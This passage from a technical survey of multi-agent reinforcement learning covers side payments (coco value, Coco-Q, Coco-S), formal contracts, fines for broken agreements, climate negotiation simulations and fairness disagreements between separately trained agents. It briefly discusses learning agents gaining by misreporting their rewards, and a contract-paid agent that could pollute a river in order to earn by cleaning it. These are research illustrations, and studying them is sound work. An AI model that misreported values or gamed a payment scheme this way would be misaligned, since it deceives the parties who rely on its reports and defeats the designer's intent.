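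If the sellers only wanted to outdo each other, both would go to the airport, where seller 2 would earn $72 more than seller 1. Half of this lead is $36, so the coco value gives seller 1 91 − 36 = $55 and seller 2 91 + 36 = $127. Seller 2 pays seller 1 $111 on sunny days and $41 on cloudy ones. Each seller receives half of their combined earnings, adjusted by the fixed $36, so seller 1 has no reason to lie about the weather. The sellers must be able to check each other's earnings for this arrangement to work.

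Transferable reward also settles most of the disagreement between the bargaining solutions. The Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions all give each agent its disagreement return plus half of the gain. If W is the highest total, agent 1 gets

u_1 = ½ (W + d_1 − d_2)

Only the disagreement point d remains in dispute. The coco value is the result when each agent makes the threat that most improves its own share. In the meeting game, these threats are the same as in Nash's later model, where agent 1 insists on A and agent 2 insists on B.

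An agent can therefore get less from the coco value than from an equilibrium, as Kalai and Kalai acknowledge. Agent 1 gets 3 at AA but only 2 from the coco value. If separate training has already led the agents to AA, agent 1 would lose by agreeing to pay, unless it believes that agent 2 would otherwise go to B and accept a reward of 0.

### Coco-Q

Sodomka, Hilliard and colleagues (2013), in *Coco-Q*, extended the coco value to Markov games with two agents. Their algorithm has the same form as Nash-Q, but at the next state s′ it uses the coco value of the agents' Q-values instead of an equilibrium:

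Q_i(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q_i(s, a) + α [r_i + γ coco_i(Q_1(s′, ·), Q_2(s′, ·))]

Suppose the agents play the meeting game repeatedly with γ = 0.9. Together they can earn 4 at every step, for a discounted total of 40. Neither can secure a lead over the other, so they split this equally and each has a value of 20. Before any payment, meeting at A is worth 3 + 18 = 21 to agent 1 and 1 + 18 = 19 to agent 2, where 18 is the discounted value of the later steps. Agent 1 therefore pays 1 to agent 2 at each step, which brings both to 20.

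Coco-Q provably converges, without the narrow conditions that Nash-Q needs. Chen, Richley and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Learning Strategic Value and Cooperation in Multi-Player Stochastic Games through Side Payments*, using the sum and the difference of the two agents' values. The sum, V_1 + V_2, changes like the value of a single agent that collects both rewards, and the difference, V_1 − V_2, changes like the value of a zero-sum game. Both problems have exactly one solution, and repeated updates lead to it. The sum and the difference determine each agent's value, so the two agents' values converge too. The agents also don't need a rule for choosing between equilibria, because every set of Q-values has exactly one coco value.

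Like Nash-Q, the algorithm needs both agents' Q-values, and an agent can gain by misreporting its own. In the meeting game, suppose agent 2 claims that AA is worth only 0.2 to it instead of 1. The agents still meet at A, but the reported total drops to 3.2, so each should get 1.6. Agent 1 pays agent 2 1.4 to make up the reported shortfall, and agent 2 actually gets 2.4 instead of the 2 it would get by reporting truthfully.

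Exaggerating has the opposite effect. If agent 2 triples its reported rewards, the agents meet at B and agent 2 has to pay 2.5, although meeting there is worth only 2 to it. Agents here gain by hiding how much they benefit, whereas in NegoSI, which has no payments, they gained by overstating their rewards.

### Payments among three or more agents

With more than two agents, some can join forces against the others, so a single lead no longer describes everyone's position. Chen and colleagues use the Harsanyi-Shapley value, which considers every possible coalition. For a coalition I, let v(I) be the largest lead in total reward that its members can secure if all the other agents unite against them. For the coalition of all n agents, v is simply the highest total. Agent i's value is

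HS_i = (1/n) Σ v(I) / C(n − 1, |I| − 1)

where the sum runs over all coalitions that include i, and C(n − 1, |I| − 1) is the number of these that have the same size as I. In other words, the formula averages v over agent i's coalitions of each size, and then averages over the sizes. With two agents, this gives the coco value.

Coco-S applies the formula to the Q-values at every state and repeats until the values agree with one another. At state s, the agents take the joint action a* with the highest total Q-value, and agent i receives

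payment_i(s) = V_i(s) − Q_i(s, a*)

A negative number means the agent pays. The payments add up to zero at every state, because the agents' values and their Q-values for a* have the same total. With the payment included, each agent's expected return from that state onwards is exactly V_i(s), so no agent has to wait until the end of the game to be compensated.

One of the tests resembles Cleanup. Three agents are in a room whose door opens only while two of them hold a lever. The agent that leaves gets 10, and the two at the lever lose 1 each. The agents are in identical positions, so each has a value of 8/3, or about 2.67. The agent that leaves therefore pays 7.33, and each of the others receives 3.67.

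In a grid game, three agents each had their own goal, and the game ended as soon as any of them reached it. Agent B started closest to its goal, so it could finish before A and C arrived. With Coco-S, A and C each paid B a total of 44.2 to let them reach their goals too. Because of its head start, B had 185.9 after payments, almost four times the 49.8 that A and C each had. A and C were still better off than if B had finished early.

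Chen and colleagues also define another extension, HS-S, in which a coalition's threats last for the rest of the game. In Coco-S, threats last for one step, after which everyone returns to the agreed values. The two versions always give the same values for two agents, but they can differ for three. In the grid game, HS-S gave B 161.6 and the others 62.0 each. So even methods that start from the same formula don't establish a single correct payment for B's cooperation.

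Coco-S converged in all the test games, while correlated-Q failed to converge in most of them. But researchers have proved that the Coco-S values are unique for only some cases, including all games with two agents and games with three agents and two states. They also have not proved that every agent in a larger group gets at least its maximin value, which it could secure by refusing to take part.

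The number of coalitions roughly doubles with each additional agent. Three agents can split into two groups in 3 ways, and twelve agents in 2,047 ways. Each split requires solving a zero-sum game at every state. Chen and colleagues reduce the work by sampling coalitions at random. In a game with twelve agents and two states, sampling was much faster and caused relatively small errors.

### Contracts that change the rewards

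Coco-Q and Coco-S calculate the payments for the agents and assume that every agent will carry out the joint action. In *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues, 2022), the agents propose payments themselves and remain free to choose their actions. A formal contract θ gives each agent i a transfer θ_i(s, a) for every state s and joint action a, and the transfers always sum to zero across agents.

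1. One agent proposes a contract.
2. The other agents accept or refuse it.
3. If all of them accept, agent i's reward becomes R_i(s, a) + θ_i(s, a). If anyone refuses, the rewards stay as they were.

The environment then enforces the payments. Suppose the agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma sign a contract under which a lone defector pays 1.5 to the cooperator.

| With the contract | Agent 2: C | Agent 2: D |
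|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: C | −1, −1 | −1.5, −1.5 |
| Agent 1: D | −1.5, −1.5 | −2, −2 |

Each agent now does better by cooperating, whatever the other does. This holds for any transfer T above 1, because cooperating is worth T − 1 more than defecting in both columns. The agents have a reason to sign, since they get −1 each instead of −2, and neither has to pay if both cooperate.

A contract like this also helps agents that learn separately. With T = 1.5, the slope for gradient ascent rises from −1 to +0.5 whatever policies the agents have, so both agents learn to cooperate.

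In Cleanup, agents would actually make payments. A contract could require the agents in the orchard to pay a fixed amount for each piece of waste that another agent removes. The cleaner would still decide when and where to clean.

### Why every equilibrium is efficient

Haupt and colleagues prove that if the agents can choose from a rich enough set of contracts, every subgame-perfect equilibrium of a fully observed Markov game with contracts has the highest possible social welfare, W. In a sketch of the argument, agent 1 proposes the contract, and d_i is agent i's return after a refusal. The sketch assumes that how the agents play after a refusal doesn't depend on which contract they refused, so d_i is fixed.

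1. Every other agent j can get d_j by refusing, so it won't accept less. Agent 1 can therefore get at most W minus the sum of the others' d_j.
2. Agent 1 can design a contract around a joint policy with welfare W. The contract adjusts the other agents' rewards so that each of them gets d_j plus a small amount ε if everyone follows the policy. An agent that departs from the policy pays a large fine, which the others share.
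3. An agent can avoid all fines by following the policy, and the payments cancel out across the group. This puts a limit on what any agent could gain later by departing from the policy, however large the fines are. A fine above this limit deters every departure.
4. If the others answer in turn, the last one accepts, because d_j + ε is more than d_j. Those before it expect this and accept as well.
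5. Agent 1 can therefore get as close as it likes to the maximum in step 1. In equilibrium it must get exactly that maximum, because otherwise it could gain by proposing a contract with a smaller ε. But it can only get the maximum if welfare is W.

The order of the answers matters in step 4. If two or more agents answer at the same time, they can all refuse even a good contract, because accepting makes no difference to an agent that expects someone else to refuse.

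The result is stronger than the one for the Markov commitment game, where mutual defection remains an equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma. With contracts, mutual defection is no longer an equilibrium outcome, because the proposer would gain by offering a contract that makes cooperation a dominant strategy.

In general, though, a contract must be able to attach a transfer to every joint action at every state, and the fines may need to be larger than anything an agent could earn. In a simulation, the program just subtracts the fine from an agent's reward, but a company might refuse to agree to a fine that could bankrupt it, or be unable to pay it.

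### Who gets the gain

The proof also shows that the proposer keeps the entire gain, because every other agent gets exactly what it would get by refusing. In the sacrifice game, agent 2 would offer a payment of 1, which covers agent 1's loss, and keep 100. If agent 1 proposed instead, it would ask for 101 and leave agent 2 with nothing.

The meeting game works the same way. If the agents play the mixed equilibrium when they have no contract, their returns are 0.75 and 0.67.

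| How the agents set the payment | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 proposes | 3.33 | 0.67 |
| Agent 2 proposes | 0.75 | 3.25 |
| A fair coin picks the proposer (average) | 2.04 | 1.96 |
| Coco value | 2 | 2 |

When agent 1 proposes, agent 2 even pays 0.33 for the privilege of meeting at agent 1's favourite place.

Choosing the proposer at random gives the agents equal gains on average, but one of them still gets the entire gain in any single negotiation. Alternating offers with a small risk of breakdown would bring each deal close to (2.04, 1.96), but the negotiation would take longer. The agents could also agree in advance to use the coco value, if they are willing to share their rewards.

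Tłuczek, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types*, trained a principal, an outside party that offers contracts to the agents, to aim for fairness. It learned to offer all the agents the same simple contract, in which payments are a linear function of results. In a multi-step social dilemma, this made the agents' outcomes equal without reducing efficiency. Instead of bargaining with one another, the agents had to rely on the principal's idea of fairness.

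### Training with random contracts

Even if a good contract exists, learning agents may not recognise it. Suppose two agents have already learned to defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and one of them proposes the contract with T = 1.5. If both keep defecting, they get −2 with or without the contract, so they have no reason to sign it, and without signing it they never learn to cooperate under it.

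Haupt and colleagues address this problem with Multi-Objective Contract Augmentation Learning (MOCA), a training method that separates learning to act from learning to negotiate.

1. The training program gives the agents random contracts from the allowed set. Each agent's policy receives the contract as an additional input, so the agent learns how to act under many different contracts.
2. The program then freezes these policies, and the agents learn which contracts to propose and accept, based on the returns they would get under each one.

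The idea comes from multi-objective reinforcement learning, where one policy learns to pursue several goals with different weights. Hughes and colleagues used random contracts in the Gifting game for a similar reason.

Suppose that in each allowed contract in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a lone defector pays the cooperator an amount T between 0 and 2. Half of the random contracts have a T above 1, so the agents get plenty of practice at cooperating. By the time they negotiate, they have learned that these contracts are worth −1 to each agent and that the other contracts are worth −2 to each.

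The experiments compared contracts with three alternatives in groups of two, four and eight agents. In joint training, all the agents maximise the total reward, which removes the conflict of interest. Separate training is ordinary independent learning. In gifting, each agent can also give some of its reward to another agent, but the gift does not depend on what the recipient does. A selfish agent has little reason to give, since the recipient can take the gift and still defect.

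Haupt and colleagues report that selfish agents learned socially optimal behaviour when they could sign contracts. The tests included single-move games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma and longer games that simulated traffic, pollution and the use of a shared resource. The journal version, *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2024), covers the same kinds of games and presents MOCA as a way to get agents to explore contracts, which they fail to do on their own.

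### Why MOCA failed in another experiment

*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, which tests differentiable commitment learning (DCL), reports that MOCA agents settled on mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma within a few iterations. This seems to contradict Haupt and colleagues' results, but the two experiments differ in several ways.

Zhu and colleagues attribute the failure to the set of contracts. They did not choose a set specifically for this game or add hand-written rules, and the agents failed to find a contract that both would accept. This explanation is plausible because most payments don't help in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If an agent pays the same amount whether it cooperates or defects, defecting still earns it 1 more than cooperating.

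The set of contracts used in training could matter a lot, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a contract sets a separate transfer between −2 and 2 for each of the four joint actions, and the training program picks all four at random. For CC to be an equilibrium, the transfer to agent 1 at CC has to be at least 1 higher than when agent 1 defects alone, and at least 1 lower than when agent 2 defects alone. Only one random contract in 48 meets both conditions, compared with one in two when the contract is a single transfer from defector to cooperator. The larger set includes every contract in the smaller one, which makes it better for the theorem, but agents that train on it would mostly learn to defect.

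The agents may also have explored too little. DCL and the mediated method both used an entropy bonus, which rewards agents for acting randomly early in training. Zhu and colleagues list no such bonus for MOCA or independent PPO, the two methods that quickly settled on defection. Independent PPO would have ended there anyway, but MOCA might have done better with more exploration. The other training settings were mostly the same for all methods, including 10,000 iterations and small neural networks with two layers of eight units, but settings that suit one method don't necessarily suit another.

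Neither explanation conflicts with the theorem, which describes the equilibria of a game with contracts but does not guarantee that learning agents will reach one. Researchers could test which explanation is right by rerunning MOCA in the same game with a single transfer from defector to cooperator, once with the entropy bonus and once without.

The results suggest that MOCA works when a designer already knows roughly which behaviour to pay for. Automated search could reduce how much the designer needs to know beforehand. *Algorithmic Contract Design with Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Molina Concha, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses Bayesian optimisation, which chooses what to test next based on the results so far. The method treats feasibility as a goal alongside performance. In social dilemmas, it efficiently found feasible contracts that greatly improved coordination and total reward.

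### Binding actions or binding payments

DCL needs no such design work in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because its agents choose from only four joint plans, one of which is CC. It also doesn't change the agents' rewards, which Zhu and colleagues consider an advantage because changing incentives may not be feasible in practice. Agents that commit to actions don't need a common unit of reward, the means to pay, or an agreed price.

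But the games in which DCL did better than MOCA were all symmetric, so neither agent had to make a permanent sacrifice. In the sacrifice game, a DCL agent playing as agent 1 should refuse every plan in which it acts, so the agents would miss a gain of 100. A contract could achieve this gain by specifying a single number, the payment for acting.

Payments also let agents respond to events that nobody foresaw. A robot paid for each delivery, instead of committed to a fixed route, can look for a way around an obstacle. But the agents will do whatever earns the payment. If the contract in Cleanup pays for each piece of waste removed, an agent that can also put waste into the river could earn money by polluting it and cleaning it again. A designer who can enforce specific actions avoids this risk, but has to find a plan that every agent would accept without being paid.

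## Setting the penalty for breaking an agreement

Agreements can also fall between binding contracts and cheap talk, if an agent can break its promise but incurs a penalty for doing so. The designer has to choose the size of the penalty. If it is too low, agents will sign and then cheat, and if it is too high, they may not sign at all.

### The smallest fine that deters cheating

Suppose two agents in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma agree to cooperate (C), and an agent that then defects (D) pays a fine F. Before the fine, D earns 1 more than C whatever the partner does, so C is the better choice if F is greater than 1.

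A fine has the same threshold as a payment from the defector to the cooperator, as the previous section showed, but it doesn't compensate the cooperator. With a fine of F = 1.5, a lone defector gets −1.5 and the cooperator still gets −3.

The fine has to be higher if some breaches go unnoticed. If the environment detects a breach with probability q, the average fine is qF, so F must be above 1/q. F must therefore be above 2 if the environment detects half of breaches, and above 10 if it detects one in ten. In a game with many steps, the fine also has to outweigh what the agent gains later from the breach. The robot that broke a deal to occupy the only charging station gained 18.2 when γ was 0.99, so a fine of 2 would not have stopped it.

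A designer who can't calculate these gains might set a very large penalty. This would be harmless if agents never made mistakes, because they would never incur it.

### When agents break agreements by accident

Learning agents explore by taking random actions, some of which break agreements. Suppose an agent breaks its agreements this way 10% of the time. Agreeing to CC raises its return from −2 to −1, but a fine of 20 lowers it by 2 on average, so the agent does better by refusing to sign.

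If accidental breaches have probability e, signing is worthwhile only if eF is less than 1. With e = 0.1, the fine therefore has to be between 1 and 10. This rough limit ignores the effect of mistakes on the game itself. If both agents choose the wrong action with probability e, with or without an agreement, signing gains them only 1 − 2e before fines. The fine then has to satisfy

1 < F < (1 − 2e)/e

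The upper limit on the fine is 98 for e = 0.01 and 8 for e = 0.1. At e = 1/3 it falls to 1, so no fine can both deter cheating and leave signing worthwhile. Agents that have just started training may choose C and D at random, regardless of what they have signed. If they do, e is 1/2 and any fine makes signing a loss.

Agents can therefore learn to refuse agreements before they learn to keep them. Hughes and colleagues avoided this problem by giving agents random contracts during training. A designer could also start with a small fine and raise it as the agents explore less. Starting with a large fine and waiting for exploration to decline may not work, because agents that have stopped signing get no practice at keeping agreements.

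### Paying to leave

Breaking an agreement is sometimes efficient. In *Advantages of a Leveled Commitment Contracting Protocol* (1996), Sandholm and Lesser propose contracts that either agent can leave by paying the other a set penalty. They show that such contracts can benefit both agents in cases where no fully binding contract would, even if the agents leave strategically.

For example, suppose a robot can promise to carry loads for another robot. In four cases out of five, it gains 1 by keeping the promise, but in the fifth its own work becomes urgent and it would lose 10. A fully binding promise is worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2 to the robot, so the robot refuses. If it can break the promise for a penalty of 2, the promise is worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, so it signs. The other robot gains 1 when it gets help. When its partner leaves, it loses 1 but collects the penalty, so it gains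 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (2 − 1) = 1 on average. Any penalty of 4 or more would stop the first robot from signing.

### Rewarding agents for signing

A designer can also reward agents for entering an agreement. *Institutional Incentives for the Evolution of Committed Cooperation* (Han, 2021) models a population whose members copy successful strategies. Before each Prisoner's Dilemma, two agents may commit to cooperate, and if both do, they share a set-up cost. An institution with a budget of u per agent spends a fraction α on rewarding agents willing to commit, and the rest on either fining those that break a commitment or rewarding those that keep it.

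Han's payoff formulas, applied to the rewards used here, show when no other strategy does better in a population whose members sign agreements, cooperate under a commitment, and defect without one.

- Signing and cheating does worse if (1 − α)u is above 1, for fines and rewards alike.
- Never signing does worse if each agent's share of the set-up cost is below 1 + αu with fines, or below 1 + u with rewards.

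With u = 2 and the whole budget spent on fines, the fine is 2, twice what is needed to deter cheating, and agents will sign if set-up costs each of them less than 1. If the institution moves 40% of the budget to rewards for signing, the fine drops to 1.2, which still deters cheating, and agents will accept a set-up cost of up to 1.8. If it spends the whole budget on rewarding compliance instead, this limit rises to 3, because agents that sign and cooperate collect all of it. Han finds that rewards promote cooperation better than fines if the budget is large enough, and that using part of the budget to reward signing helps whether the rest goes to rewards or fines. But an institution has to keep paying rewards for as long as agents comply, while it spends little on fines if they deter cheating.

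In this model, mistakes about whether to sign help. When everyone signs, agents that would cooperate even without a commitment do as well as those that wouldn't, so they can spread by chance and leave the population open to exploitation by non-signers. Occasional failures to sign put these unconditional cooperators at a disadvantage. Accidental breaches after signing have no such benefit in the calculation above.

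### Climate negotiations in RICE-N

*AI for Global Climate Cooperation* (Zhang, Williams and colleagues, 2025) studies penalties on a larger scale, in simulated climate negotiations. It presents RICE-N, a simulation of the world economy and climate in which each region is a learning agent. A region that cuts its emissions bears the cost, while all regions share the benefit. Every five simulated years, the regions make proposals, accept or reject them, and then set their savings, emission cuts, trade and tariffs. Zhang and colleagues tested two protocols.

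- In Bilateral Negotiation, each region sends every other region a pair of mitigation rates, one that it promises and one that it requests. A region has to meet the highest rate in any proposal that takes effect for it.
- In Basic Club, regions propose a common rate. Those that accept a rate form a club, and the club puts tariffs on goods from regions that do less.

Both protocols greatly reduced warming with only a small drop in production, and spread the cost of cutting emissions more evenly than without negotiation. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, the tariffs made clubs self-sustaining in the configurations tested. However, a uniform tariff can act as a carbon tax on developing regions unless they receive money or technology in return.

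Tariffs on outsiders encourage participation by making it more expensive to stay out, whereas fines for breaking an agreement discourage it by making signing riskier.

### Penalties that did not hurt

Earlier experiments with RICE-N show that it can be hard to tell whether a penalty works. Wozny, Renting and colleagues (2023), in *AI4GCC*, developed a version of Basic Club for a competition based on the 2022 release. Over a simulated century, temperatures rose by 4.43°C without a protocol and by 2.09°C with the club. When regions could join a club and then ignore its rate, the rise was 3.20°C, so the option to defect cancelled almost half of the club's reduction in warming. In another variant, a region that defected once faced the maximum tariff for the rest of the simulation. That variant was not among the designs with the best combinations of warming and output.

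The tariffs probably contributed little to these results. In a companion paper with the same title (*AI4GCC*, 2023), Renting, Wozny and colleagues had all the other regions impose a fixed tariff on one randomly chosen region. They ran this test 1,000 times at each of three tariff levels and found no significant effect on that region's reward. The simulation reduced the importer's consumption but did not penalize the exporter for unsold goods. In a further test, regions that imposed tariffs lost 0.02% to 6.5% of their own reward.

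Action masking, which removes any action that would violate an agreement, did constrain the regions. Masking can produce large emission cuts without any learning. If rates run from 0 to 9 and a region accepts each of 26 random requests with probability 1/2, it has a 94% chance of being bound to a rate of at least 8. Renting and colleagues found that Bilateral Negotiation performed better after one training episode than after extensive training.

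This may also explain a puzzling result in *Exploring Global Climate Cooperation through AI* (Marjou, Braud and Fromentoux, 2023). With the default protocol, warming fell from 5.8 to 3.0 degrees, but the regions' total reward also fell, from 165.5 to 152.9. None of the 27 regions gained, and one lost 27%. The agreements were worse than no deal by the agents' own rewards, which gave little weight to the climate. Marjou and colleagues could not identify why agents would accept them.

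These criticisms apply to the 2022 release. Wozny and Erman Acar co-wrote both competition papers and the 2025 paper, so the 2025 results do not necessarily have the same flaws.

### An experiment with three levels of fine

Anne Moll-Elsborg, Oskar Bohn Lassen and Francisco Camara Pereira tested fines more directly in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Global Climate Policy Cooperation*. Four identical agents play for 70 policy years, from 2016 to 2085, and each year has three stages.

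1. Each agent sends every other agent a promise and a request, both of which concern efforts to cut methane. Each can be 0, 0.5 or 1.
2. The agents accept or reject the proposals. An agent's commitment is the highest level in any accepted agreement that applies to it.
3. Each agent chooses its actual effort on methane, energy and land use, and how much to invest in protection against climate damage. An agent that does less on methane than its commitment requires pays a fixed fine.

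A neural network trained to imitate a climate model converts total emissions into warming. Damage grows with the fourth power of the temperature rise, and the cost of cutting emissions grows with the square of the effort. Each agent's reward is minus the sum of its damage, its costs and any fine. The agents learn independently with PPO. They can see one another's proposals, acceptances and commitments, but nothing forces them to comply.

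The researchers compared the trained agents with a fixed policy in which all four make the same effort every year. At medium climate damage, this equal-effort policy gives each agent a return of −21.78, for a total of −87.12. If one agent free-rides by doing less, its own return rises slightly, to −21.69, while the others' returns drop to −21.87 each.

The table shows results at medium damage, as ranges over three training runs. Collective reward excludes the fines, and accepted effort is the average level an agent committed to.

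| Fine | Collective reward | Commitments broken | Accepted effort | Peak warming (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −89.50 to −88.15 | – | – | 1.539–1.560 |
| Low | −85.86 to −85.10 | 5–15 of 69 | 0.11–0.68 | 1.470–1.483 |
| Medium | −85.57 to −85.25 | 0 | 0.19–0.83 | 1.467–1.473 |
| High | −88.53 to −85.71 | 0 | 0.00–0.32 | 1.467–1.476 |

Without fines, the agents did worse than the equal-effort policy. A low fine was enough for them to outperform it, and a medium fine also ended the breaches. The low fine seems to have been only about 0.01 per breach, since agents paid between 0.05 and 0.15 in total for 5 to 15 breaches.

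Under the high fine, the agents again broke no commitments, but they committed to much less, and in at least one case to nothing. A perfect compliance record can mean that agents promised very little. Peak warming was about the same as under the medium fine, so the agents still cut emissions without ambitious promises. Rewards were lower in some runs, and the worst individual return was −23.72, compared with −21.92 under the medium fine. The lower rewards probably came from how the agents divided the work and how much they spent on protection. Concentrating effort on one agent raises the total cost when costs grow with the square of effort.

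The pattern matches the earlier calculation, in which agents that still explore avoid signing when fines are large. But the experiment doesn't show that exploration caused it, because the table describes the final policies, which no longer explore. Recording accidental breaches during training, or switching off exploration for actions covered by an agreement, would test this explanation.

### How far the results reach

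With only three runs per setting, there is a 1 in 20 chance that all three runs of one setting would beat all three of the other even if the two were equally good. The evidence that a low or medium fine helps is stronger, because all six runs with one beat all three runs without a fine, which would happen by chance only 1 time in 84. The results don't show whether the low or the medium fine is better. It is also uncertain whether the high fine does harm, since its range overlaps with those for no fine and the low fine, and its best run came within 0.14 of the worst run with the medium fine. The ranges for accepted effort overlap too.

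An outcome that beats the equal-effort policy isn't necessarily efficient either. That policy is a fixed reference point, and the researchers did not calculate the best possible policy.

The experiment also tested fines only at medium damage, where agents without fines fell 1% to 3% short of the equal-effort policy. At high damage, agents without fines fell 8% to 10% short, so a good agreement would have helped most there.

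The agents were identical, which makes it easier to find one fine that suits them all. Suppose one agent can gain 12 by cheating, while another gains only 1 from the agreement and breaks it by accident 10% of the time. Deterring the first agent takes a fine above 12, but the second won't sign if the fine is above 10, so the designer would have to set different fines for them.

Real countries differ in income, climate damage and bargaining power, and Moll-Elsborg and colleagues present their results as evidence about mechanisms, not predictions about countries. Their agreements are also between pairs of agents, and the environment detects every breach and collects the fine. The Paris Agreement involves many countries and relies on transparency, reputation and reciprocity. No central authority can fine a country that misses its target.

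## When the parties disagree about fairness or about the facts

Most of the agents described so far negotiated with copies of themselves or with partners from the same training run. But two companies might train their agents separately before bringing them together. Agents that train together can develop habits that work only with each other. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) gives an example from Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen and a reward. Training with MAPPO, a multi-agent version of PPO, lowered the agents' score with competent but unfamiliar partners by about 52 points, to 11.5. The agents had settled into fixed routes through the kitchen and collided more often with partners that took different ones.

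Agents whose interests conflict can fail to cooperate because their owners have different ideas of a fair deal. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) study this problem in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*.

### One way to cooperate, or several

Separately trained agents can cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma because cooperation has one obvious meaning there. Stastny and colleagues contrast such dilemmas with bargaining problems, which have several Pareto-efficient equilibria that the owners rank differently. Some bargaining problems are symmetric, meaning that if the agents can get returns of (a, b), they can also get (b, a). Flipping a fair public coin is then a natural compromise, and every impartial fairness rule selects it. In asymmetric problems, such as the meeting game, reasonable rules select different outcomes.

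Suppose agent 1's owner trained it to follow the utilitarian rule, so it always goes to A. Agent 2's owner chose the egalitarian rule, so agent 2 follows a public coin that comes up A with probability 1/3.

| Rules | Agent 1's return | Agent 2's return |
|---|---|---|
| Both utilitarian | 3 | 1 |
| Both egalitarian | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| Agent 1 utilitarian, agent 2 egalitarian | 1 | 0.33 |

Both agents would do better if they shared a rule, whichever one it was. Whenever the coin picks B, each agent sees its partner depart from the joint policy it considers fair. If they treat this as defection, they may make things worse by punishing each other. Agent 1 could always go to A and agent 2 could always go to B, in which case they would never meet again.

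### Testing agents from separate training runs

In four environments, Stastny and colleagues compared self-play, in which agents play with the partners they trained with, and cross-play, in which they play with partners from other training runs.

- The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.
- The Coin Game, in which two agents collect red and blue coins on a grid. Any coin is worth 1, but taking a coin of the partner's colour costs the partner 2.
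- A repeated game like the meeting game, with returns of (4, 1) at one place and (2, 2) at the other.
- An asymmetric Coin Game, in which the agents can collect some coins only together. Always doing so gives the highest total but favours one agent. The other agent can catch up by sometimes taking a coin that only it can collect.

The first two are dilemmas with one obvious form of cooperation, and the last two are asymmetric bargaining problems.

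One learning method was LOLA, in which each agent accounts for how its own update will change the other agent's next update. The other was approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT), which trains a joint policy that maximises a chosen welfare function and a second policy that punishes the partner. The agent follows the first policy until it detects a defection, then switches to the second for a while. Some amTFT agents used a utilitarian welfare function, and others used an inequity-averse one, which subtracts a penalty from the total reward when the agents' recent rewards differ.

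Scoring the outcomes with a single fairness rule would have meant taking sides, so the researchers measured how close each outcome came to the best possible value under each rule and used the higher result. Scores run from 0, when the agents fail to cooperate, to 1, when they reach the best possible value under at least one rule. In the meeting game, the mismatched agents reach 33% of the highest total and 20% of the highest egalitarian value, so they would score 0.33.

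In the two dilemmas, agents from separate runs usually cooperated. In the bargaining problems, they did slightly worse than in self-play if they had the same rule, and much worse if they had different rules. LOLA agents were never given a rule. In the repeated matching game, their training runs ended at different efficient outcomes, so agents from different runs often failed to coordinate.

The table shows the cross-play scores of amTFT agents in the asymmetric Coin Game, including agents that accept both rules.

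| First agent's rules | Second agent: utilitarian | Second agent: inequity-averse | Second agent: both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Inequity-averse | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Both | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

When the agents followed different fairness rules, they scored 0.12 with the rules assigned one way and 0.92 with them swapped. The paper does not explain this gap, but a likely reason is that the agents have different roles. A utilitarian agent that benefits more from the shared coins may punish its partner for taking the other kind. With the rules swapped, the agent that benefits more would tolerate this, but its utilitarian partner would not want to take those other coins. Disagreement about fairness therefore seems to do most harm when each agent holds the rule that suits it, which is also the rule that agent's owner is most likely to choose.

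The amTFT agents punished each other for following a different rule in the asymmetric Coin Game, but not in the matching game, where an agent gains nothing by going to the other place. They kept missing each other in that game because they had no way to respond to the disagreement.

The selection of runs may have sharpened the contrast between rules. In the matching game, some agents trained on the utilitarian rule learned the egalitarian outcome instead, and the researchers discarded them. In the asymmetric Coin Game, nearly all LOLA agents leaned towards equality, so the nominally different rules were similar in practice and caused little additional failure.

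### Accepting more than one rule

Stastny and colleagues' remedy is to give an agent a set of acceptable rules.

1. The agent starts with one rule from its set.
2. If its partner seems to be following a different fairness rule, the agent picks a rule from its set again at random.
3. If its partner is defecting, the agent punishes it as before.

Checking for disagreement first keeps the agent from punishing a partner that is only trying to be fair in another way. In the worst pairing in the table, the score rose from 0.12 to 0.69 when only the inequity-averse agent accepted both rules, and to 0.91 when only the utilitarian agent did. In the matching game, agents failed to coordinate only if there was no rule that both accepted.

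In the meeting game, if both agents accept both rules, each new pair of random choices has an even chance of matching. But an agent that accepts both rules ends up following the rule of a partner that accepts only one. The table gives the agents' returns once they have stopped switching.

| | Agent 2 accepts only egalitarian | Agent 2 accepts both |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 accepts only utilitarian | 1, 0.33 | 3, 1 |
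| Agent 1 accepts both | 1.67, 1.67 | 2.33, 1.33 |

Each owner does better with a flexible agent if the other agent is rigid, and with a rigid agent if the other is flexible. The owners therefore face a new bargaining problem when they choose their agents' rules. If both choose rigid agents, each hoping the other's will be flexible, they get the worst result.

Stastny and colleagues argue that this trade-off between robust cooperation and exploitability is fundamental. Suppose each rule's joint policy is an equilibrium, and each agent insists on the rule that favours it. Agent 2 then plays its part in the egalitarian equilibrium, so agent 1 can get at most 1.67. Likewise, agent 2 can get at most 1 from a utilitarian agent 1. A policy that does better than this against partners with other rules can't be part of such an equilibrium, so some partner could exploit it. Communication does not remove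 the limit, although it could help the agents reach it.

An amTFT agent must also know its partner's rewards, both during training and afterwards, and the partner may have reason to misreport them. The designers have to list the fairness rules in advance. Stastny and colleagues suggest training agents to discuss the principles behind the rules, such as the axioms of the bargaining solutions, instead of switching between rules at random.

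### Later answers

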